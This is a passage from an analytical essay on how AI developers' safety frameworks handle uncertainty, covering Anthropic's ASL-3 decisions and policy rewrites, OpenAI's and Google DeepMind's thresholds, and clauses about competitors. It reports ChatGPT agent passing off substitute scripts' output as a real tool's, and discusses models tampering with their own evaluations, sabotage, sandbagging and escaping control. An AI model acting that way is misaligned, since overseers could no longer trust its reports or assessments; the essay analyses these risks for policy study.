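Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4, which it released under the lower ASL-2 standard even though the model's scores of 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks also fell in the middle zone. Anthropic had better evidence for this decision than those two scores, including a smaller improvement in the trial (1.7 times). But in discussing the virology results, it said that Sonnet 4 remained below the *rule-in* mark, and a score below that mark isn't enough to rule the danger out.

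The decision took computing power and staff time, and lost Anthropic some legitimate business. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, which are language models that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The classifiers add "moderate" computing costs and inevitably block some harmless requests. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights.

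Anthropic limited the burden of these protections by reserving the right to remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. Eight days before it activated ASL-3 and had to meet the accompanying security standard, it also made that standard easier to meet by amending a footnote in its policy. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. According to Anthropic's change log, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

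### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks, and treated it as "High" capability in biology. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this. But its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it argued that several seemingly minor improvements could together carry a model over it. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, because each release might look like too small a change to have crossed the threshold.

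SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten questions that required deep literature searches. It chose questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly in nearly every run. But when it could not get a biological design tool to work, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. On questions about fixing laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier OpenAI models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. Seven outside experts thought the agent could considerably speed up people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

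OpenAI gave people with scientific training outside biology quizzes about producing anthrax and the poison abrin. On abrin they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. But OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and listed it among its tests of the agent's safeguards. Participants used a pre-release version of the product, whereas those in Anthropic's trial used a model with its safeguards removed. The results therefore offer little reassurance about what the agent could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

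OpenAI's precaution applied to every conversation with the agent. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a second model checked whether the answer was safe to show the user. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught about 84% of the exchanges it should have blocked, but about 35% of those it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more dangerous exchanges even though this would sometimes mean blocking safe ones. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said that releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune (2025)).

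The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had implemented the security controls for High models, and added that outsiders could not really check such a claim. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High too, explaining the decision in almost the same words. A precaution it had taken because it was unsure about one product was becoming its normal practice for its best models.

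### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind builds the safety buffer into its tests. The framework it announced in 2024 sets capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one of these levels. In version 2.0 of the framework, it defined an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

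In August 2025, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for a level at which a model could significantly help people with few resources develop weapons of mass destruction. The model also met an alert threshold for cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that Google had started the review because the model was exceptionally different from earlier ones, and that the company took precautions while it continued to evaluate the risk.

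Google made a comparable decision about Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The model's predecessor had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google ran additional tests on the new model. According to a passage of the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable and again reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level. Google kept its existing mitigations. To interpret such tests, Google DeepMind had studied real high-impact cyberattacks and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step and how much AI might reduce it.

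An alert therefore commits Google to less than a failed rule-out commits Anthropic. Google mainly has to do more testing, after which it can decide that the model is still below the critical level, as it did here. That decision may be right, and it avoids burdening users because of a test designed to go off early. But the alert can stay on for successive models while Google keeps reaching the same conclusion. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), welcomed the lower tier of capability levels that Google added that April, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

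Google DeepMind also states that its measures would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection. This is reasonable, since an attacker can use the least protected model, but it also gives every developer a reason not to be the first to adopt safeguards.

### When models pass the tests

A rule-out standard depends on tests of dangerous capabilities that safe models fail. Once a model passes them, the company has to find harder tests, add the safeguards or rely on something other than tests. Anthropic reached this stage with AI R&D-4, its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could fully do the job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. It then needs ASL-3 security and a written argument that identifies the main risks from misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what its developer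 intended) and explains how the company has reduced those risks.

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 barely reached the marks that Anthropic had set for a straightforward rule-out. The company then surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the whole job. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, to avoid relying on close calls.

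Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and went well past several of the marks. Anthropic reported these results, among others:

| Task | Mark | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI computations | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 times with an experimental setup |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | About 21 to 22 at best |
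| Forecasting from past data, hard version (lower is better) | Error of 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the low-level code 300 times faster. The best result, a 427-fold speedup, came from running the same model with different software to organise its work. If better software can more than double a score, a developer cannot safely treat its own test results as the limit of what a model can do.

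Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were no longer useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked them whether better tools and software could, within three months, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought such a replacement was already possible.

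Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarised the survey as 0 out of 16. It had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against ruling out that the model had reached the threshold. The employees gave substantial reasons for doubting the model, such as its difficulty revising plans and keeping track of large codebases. But Anthropic considered the case for ruling it out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone".

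Anthropic later used the survey in a wider risk report. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw none. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic told employees that their answers were a main input into the decision, and one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short.

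METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. (Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, a power that METR disclosed and hopes to remove in future reviews.)

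Another weakness of the tests was that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was evaluating it. The company did not think this had created a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to interfere with its own assessment.

### The sabotage report

Soon after the launch, Anthropic published its promised *Sabotage Risk Report*, which considers whether the model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The report puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

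The argument has four main claims. Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, partly because similar earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals. It is very unlikely that the model could hide them from those tests. The model is also not good enough at concealed reasoning or complex long-term plans to do ambitious harm while Anthropic monitors it.

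Anthropic wrote the report so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The last two claims, however, are assessments of what the model can do, so Anthropic still has to make those hard judgements. The report is still an improvement because it gives reasons that critics can challenge one by one, although Anthropic redacted some passages for security and commercial reasons. Anthropic also concedes that the argument from earlier models won't cover all future ones, since it works only while each new model closely resembles one that people have already used widely.

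By May 2026 Anthropic could sometimes avoid the problem by comparing models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the assessment of the new one.

### Costly precaution or convenient doubt

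Outsiders can learn something about a company's beliefs from a precaution that the company would have refused to take if it did not take the danger seriously. By this test, the decisions of 2025 are some evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI were concerned. Anthropic could have pointed out that 2.53 was below its limit of 2.8, and OpenAI could have released its agent and said that nobody had shown it to be dangerous. Both instead accepted extra work and annoyed some customers.

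These costs were modest, however, at least compared with holding back a leading model. By the break-even rule, a cheap safeguard against a huge disaster is worth having even if the disaster is very unlikely, so adopting one shows only that a company puts the probability above some low figure. The companies also benefited, since a label such as "High capability" advertises a powerful product and a record of precautions would help them if anything went wrong.

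The less flattering reading is that a company that judges its own uncertainty can decide when it is too uncertain to rule out a danger. The best evidence for this comes from another threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it still had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6. The model had exceeded the rule-out mark on all six computational biology tasks for the first time. Yet Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold and released it under ASL-3 rather than a higher standard. The version of its policy that took effect just before the release of Opus 4 was still in force, and its phrase "sufficiently far below" would naturally be read as requiring more than a finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

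Anthropic could reply that a trial with experts supported its decision. In that trial, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it still made errors that would have caused the experts' protocols to fail. But participants with Opus 4 had also made critical errors, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to that model.

One difference is that the next set of safeguards was ready in May 2025. Anthropic had decided after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to prepare ASL-3 early, which was prudent and made the later precaution much easier. By February 2026, it had still not worked out detailed safeguards for AI R&D-5, the autonomy threshold above AI R&D-4. A rule-out standard puts pressure on a company to conclude that a danger is absent when it lacks the safeguard it would otherwise need. That pressure can affect even an honest evaluator, especially when the evidence rests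 on impressions and a staff survey.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that the system for making such decisions had "broken down" and every other company's was worse. This seems fair to Anthropic, which published most of the facts that critics now use against it. The precautions of 2025 are good evidence that these companies would accept moderate burdens while in doubt, but much weaker evidence that they would hold back a valuable model for the same reason, because in none of these cases did doubt alone stop a release.

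## Keeping commitments flexible because the future is unclear

A developer that doesn't know what its future models will be able to do can respond by promising less in advance. This has some merit, because a company that commits now to specific tests and safeguards for a model two generations away may later find that the tests measure the wrong thing and the safeguards cost a lot and protect nobody. But if the company can rewrite a promise whenever it learns something new, outsiders have little to hold it to.

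Anthropic's policy is the most useful case because the company first promised to stop under certain conditions and has published a log of its changes to the policy since then.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version came out in September 2023. Anthropic defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards that each would require, and committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that even this version had a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. (Both researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, a nonprofit in London.)

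The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents several changes from October 2024 as lessons from experience. The company stopped naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and promised instead to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to up to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequency over quality. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would now trigger more tests instead of stronger safeguards.

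Other changes are harder to attribute to learning. Anthropic widened the emergency exception to cover any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that by March 2025 the company had also dropped a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Still, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

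Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer contains that sentence. Anthropic now lists four thresholds in a table, with its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For known weapons the two columns nearly match, because Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections whatever its rivals do. For automated research they differ widely. Anthropic recommends that developers have a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that not even the developer's own chief executive could get round the controls. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models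 for dangerous tendencies and publish what it finds.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but does not consider hard commitments. A risk report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains whether their benefits justify it.

Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by July. Most of the revisions were small. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, request an external review of a risk report. But Anthropic has kept changing the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 replaced the junior-researcher threshold, and the one above it, with a single threshold at which a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic also stopped promising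 the written argument about risks that the lower threshold had required.

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if gains in computing power and efficiency together normally make systems 9 times more powerful in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make them about 81 times more powerful. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that it has found this hard to define.

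That difficulty is real, since there is no agreed measure of the speed of AI progress. But Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold in the same month that it said its case that its model had not reached that threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model. The timing looks bad, though it may mean little, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it for a year.

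### Limited foresight and collective action

Only one of Anthropic's two reasons for the rewrite is about uncertainty. The company says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed, and it has found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". So it has replaced the numbered safety levels that earlier versions had for future models. It now asks developers for a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and leaves them to decide how to achieve that.

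The second reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone may lose out. The total danger depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

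Uncertainty and competition are separate reasons for keeping commitments flexible. Even if a company knew exactly how dangerous each model was and what would make it safe, it could still expect to lose by paying for safety alone. If there were only one AI developer in the world, it would have no competitors to lose to, but it would still be uncertain about the risks and what safety requires.

The two reasons also support different changes. A company that doesn't know which safeguards will work has a reason to leave its methods open, but it can still promise not to go ahead without a strong argument. Fear of falling behind is a reason not to make that promise, but it doesn't justify being vague about methods. Anthropic made both changes when it replaced the lists with strong arguments and, at the highest threshold, made the strong argument a recommendation that it doesn't promise to follow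 if other companies don't. A reader who accepts that it's hard to foresee which safeguards will work can easily assume that this also justifies the second change, but that change depends on a judgement about competition.

Leaving the methods open also has a drawback, because someone has to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. It says that ideally third parties would decide, but under its own policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do.

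Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on what it knows about its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies, and will have to use its judgement.

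When the evidence about competitors is unclear, then, neither promise requires a delay. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. So the company knows no more or less about its rivals than before, but the burden of proof has moved. Doubt about them once kept the strong safeguards in place, and now it leaves Anthropic free to go without. (The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations as well, which is welcome but binds it to nothing.)

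### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's assessment

Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, thinks a safety policy should provide as much protection as possible relative to the burden it places on the business. He thinks the old policy partly succeeded because it got many departments to work together on stopping jailbreaks, the tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, which he doubts they would otherwise have done. The goal was ambitious but achievable, although he isn't sure it was worth all the effort.

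The next goal was protection against hackers working for states, which people inside Anthropic understood the old policy to require once models became capable enough, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Williams and Freund report his view that the highest level on the research institute RAND's five-level security scale is not currently achievable.

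He also argues that the harsh consequences distorted the company's judgement, because staff have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means ruinous costs or a pause. This is his best argument, and it fits what happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had no further safeguards ready for certain thresholds, and it found that the model had not crossed them. The new policy allows the company to say that a model is dangerous without shutting itself down.

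Anthropic can more easily be honest about risk under its new policy, but partly because a finding of danger now requires less of it. The old policy would have forced the company to act on such a finding. Under the new one, it can report a high risk and carry on, provided its leaders think the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also still has some incentive to understate risk. If it finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and it relies on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it has to publish extra analysis. If those comparisons play a major role, it also needs the approval of its board and the Trust.

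Karnofsky makes a more specific point about foresight than the policy does. Early supporters of such policies imagined that tests would reveal a line between safe and dangerous models, and that a company reaching it could then raise the alarm. But nine months after adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on evidence like that would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. If he is right, evidence good enough to stop a company may never come in time, as critics of voluntary policies have long feared.

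Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in return, which they think was the best of the three. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

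They still list several worries. Dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and a pessimistic risk report won't shock anyone the way a pause would. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding any transparency. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust requests a review, a power it gained in April.

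Two of their suggestions would have put little burden on Anthropic. It could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither depends on knowing the future or on what competitors do, so neither of Anthropic's reasons explains why it left them out. They also thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, since Anthropic itself says that only collective rules can solve a collective problem. Amodei has since called for binding rules, which partly answers that complaint.

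Williams and Freund seem right that honesty about constraints is better than an empty promise, but that judgment also counts against Anthropic's past conduct. As they point out, if the company was never likely to pause, it let people believe for more than two years in a commitment that meant less than it seemed to. That record is a reason to give the new promises less credit until Anthropic has kept some of them when doing so meant giving up something significant.

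### Seven frameworks compared

Most of Anthropic's competitors kept their commitments flexible from the start. The table compares Anthropic's latest policy with six others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. The entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe the versions of their frameworks that METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and GovAI compared in late 2025. "Implied" marks what a company doesn't state but readers can infer.

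| Company | What is uncertain | Who decides | Default while in doubt | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Which tests will reveal a danger and which safeguards will work | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if comparisons with rivals play a major role | Existing protections stay, and work continues if leaders think the benefits justify the risks | The strictest standards are recommendations for the industry |
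| OpenAI | What people will later be able to get out of a model | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | More tests, with early work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment itself, which is partly subjective | An "appropriate governance function" | The risk counts as acceptable unless an assessment indicates that the model has reached a listed level | Rivals' models help determine what risk is acceptable |
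| Meta | Whether a catastrophe would depend on this model (implied) | Meta (implied) | Work continues unless Meta finds a critical risk that it cannot mitigate | A risk is not critical if the same thing could happen without the model |
| xAI | Which thresholds and procedures will prove useful (implied) | xAI (implied) | Left open | xAI lists measures that it "may utilize" |
| Microsoft | How to assess frontier risks, a young field | Microsoft, from test results and outside factors | A judgement among four levels of risk | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including other companies' open models |
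| Amazon | Whether a model gives material help beyond public sources (implied) | Amazon (implied) | No special safeguards until tests show that a model has crossed a threshold | Only help beyond public research and existing tools counts |

All seven companies make the final decision themselves. Amazon uses a plain rule-in standard, and Google DeepMind's default is close to one, although its early warnings can prompt precautions sooner. METR also found that Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

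The strictest sentence in any of the frameworks is in OpenAI's, which says that if a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Development continued with isolated test environments, extra protection for the model's weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and could interrupt risky actions.

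Whether this was consistent with the framework depends on how one reads it. The duty to halt applies to a model that *reaches* the level, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. The company may also have regarded its new controls as the missing Critical standard, though it did not say so. Either way, OpenAI responded to the doubt by strengthening security, without a halt. The measures were substantial and OpenAI disclosed them the day after reaching its conclusion, so it was not ignoring its own policy. But the case suggests that even a strict rule becomes flexible if it doesn't cover situations where nobody is sure whether a model has reached the level.

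Having two documents also gives developers flexibility. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate framework to comply with laws such as California's, which requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. OpenAI says its original framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping those practices in a voluntary document probably makes them easier to change.

### Marginal risk and competitors' models

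Most of the exceptions in the table depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this a sensible measure in general. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the total risk, but evaluators can compare what people achieve with and without a model.

The result of a marginal risk assessment depends on what evaluators compare the model with. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Those baselines are fixed, but at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 made some use of one that changes over time, a competitor's latest model. Nuclear energy and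 transport regulators also use marginal risk, but Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people.

A moving baseline can let risk keep rising through small increases. Suppose each new release raises the total risk by 10%, and every company considers a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe began at 1%, it is now 2.6%, although no company has approved an increase of more than 10%. Measuring the tenth release against the original baseline would show a 159% increase, which someone might have objected to.

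This assumes that the increases last and add up. If new models replace old ones, or defences improve in the meantime, the total will grow more slowly or even fall. The sum shows only that a series of honest comparisons, each finding a small increase, can't rule out that the increases are adding up.

The clauses about competitors go further by letting a developer relax its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The argument for them is that if a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, blocking the same help elsewhere costs money and protects nobody.

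Williams and colleagues say that before relying on this argument, a company would have to show that its rival's model has the dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to assess dangerous capabilities and safeguards even in their own models. For a rival's model, they may have only published scores, which can come from different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities, and they may be unable to see some of its safeguards. Commercial pressure also tempts companies to think a competitor is careless.

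The third point is even harder to establish. For misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing by using both. The last condition is the least likely, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. A less capable but famous product may also attract people who would never have found the riskier one.

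The argument mostly fails for accidents. If one model sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second model that does the same exposes more people to such advice. The same goes for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is just under 2%, so the second developer nearly doubles the risk, even if the first was reckless.

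Google DeepMind seems to recognise this distinction. It lists rivals' models among the factors it considers when judging whether its safeguards against misuse are adequate, but leaves them out of the corresponding list for models that can accelerate or automate AI research. It allows comparisons with other models' security in both cases.

OpenAI attaches the most explicit conditions to its clause. It must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is.

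The last condition would help if every company followed it. No two could keep undercutting each other, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. But they could all weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the weakest developer outside the arrangement, and if that developer has none, theirs could be minimal. "Meaningfully" is also not quantified, so ten adjustments could each pass the test and still add up to a large increase in risk.

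Anthropic's May 2025 policy had fewer conditions. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards because the added risk would be small, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The current policy goes further on disclosure, with Anthropic promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it believes they add little to the risk competitors already pose. This is the best answer to the ratchet in any of the seven frameworks, since a series of absolute assessments could reveal a rise in risk that each comparison would miss. However, it depends on Anthropic being able to estimate absolute risk, which companies have already found difficult.

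Meta's framework counts a risk as critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If Meta and a competitor released equally dangerous models in the same week, Meta's model wouldn't count as critical, because the catastrophe could occur with the competitor's model alone. If the competitor used the same rule, its model wouldn't count either. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have caused it. Each owner could say that its mine made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

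Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall. A single careless release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards quickly, or each company could add a little risk at a time without anyone noticing the total. They think comparisons with competitors need much more scrutiny before anyone treats the practice as normal, though they don't want to abolish it. This seems a mild demand, given how much a company would need to know about its rivals to use such a clause properly.

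### Do the frameworks claim to know too much?

Companies defend flexible commitments by saying how little they know. In April 2025, Collman and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, argued that the companies' frameworks imply far more knowledge than the companies have.

They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. The companies have plans for avoiding the mines they can detect, and some are working on better detectors, but they make almost no allowance for the mines they can't detect. They argue that a proper framework would include estimates of the chances that the company has failed to foresee a dangerous capability, that its tests miss one, and that its safeguards are inadequate. None of the five frameworks they examined had a process for making these estimates.

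If a company has a 90% chance of foreseeing a dangerous capability, a 90% chance of detecting it once foreseen and a 90% chance of then controlling it, it has only about a 73% chance of doing all three.

The paper shows how small omissions can make the companies sound surer than they are. Google DeepMind, for example, promised to apply safeguards to models that "pose risks", when it could only apply them to models that it *assessed* as posing risks. A dangerous model that passed the tests would get no extra safeguards. The paper argues that other industries assume they have missed some risks. Oil companies separate the risks they have formally documented from those they have not, and investigate accidents and near misses so that they can document more of them. NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

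The essay covers frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced, and part of its criticism no longer applies. OpenAI now treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and plans to use cautious estimates if a model underperforms on purpose. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It has also added a provisional threshold for harmful manipulation, a danger that it says researchers have only begun to study. The earlier Anthropic framework discussed in the MIRI essay left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not understand persuasion well enough. Anthropic now says that advanced AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that developers should then consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

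The paper had also objected that Anthropic never explained why the benefits of its work outweighed the risks. Anthropic's risk reports now have to include that explanation, though it doesn't have to be in numbers.

Much of the criticism still holds. Google DeepMind will treat a model's risk as acceptable if an assessment finds that the model has reached none of the listed levels, on the grounds that it "should not possess" the necessary capabilities. This again treats a test result as a fact about the model. The company still derives its critical levels from the main *foreseeable* routes to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is measurable, among other criteria, and moves others to a research list with looser requirements. This makes testing easier, but nobody has shown that the worst dangers are the easiest to measure. None of the three frameworks requires any probability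 estimates.

The best reply is that a developer can deal sensibly with a danger without estimating its probability. Engineers who aren't sure how much weight a bridge will carry build it much stronger than they expect to need. Similarly, a rule-out standard adds protection whenever test results are unclear. Inventing a probability for dangers nobody has thought of would not improve on this, and people would soon treat the number as a measurement. NASA can test its components many times, but AI developers have no comparable record for the disasters that worry them.

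Collman and colleagues would say that even a guess exposes a company's reasoning to criticism, and that a very uncertain company should give a wide range. That's reasonable, but a range from 0.1% to 50% would not settle whether the company should stop. They also think that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with the present level of understanding, and that seeing this shouldn't require a detailed formal assessment. They should explain their reasoning for that claim, as they ask companies to do.

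But the engineer's reply works only if doubt leads to more protection. Anthropic had some grounds for making it while the company promised not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The reply is harder to justify now that, at the most dangerous threshold, the company no longer has to wait when it is in doubt about the model or its rivals. A developer can reasonably say that the future is too unclear for it to calculate the risk, or that it is too unclear to fix every precaution in advance. If it says both and won't promise to stop when in doubt, it is using the same uncertainty to avoid both estimating the risk and keeping the safety margin that was supposed to replace the estimate.

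## Opposing legislation until there is more evidence

Many opponents of AI legislation argue that lawmakers should not impose costly obligations until there is good evidence of a risk. Companies that keep their own promises flexible reason similarly, saying they need to learn more before they commit themselves. The evidence-first argument played a large part in the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

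### The argument and its premises

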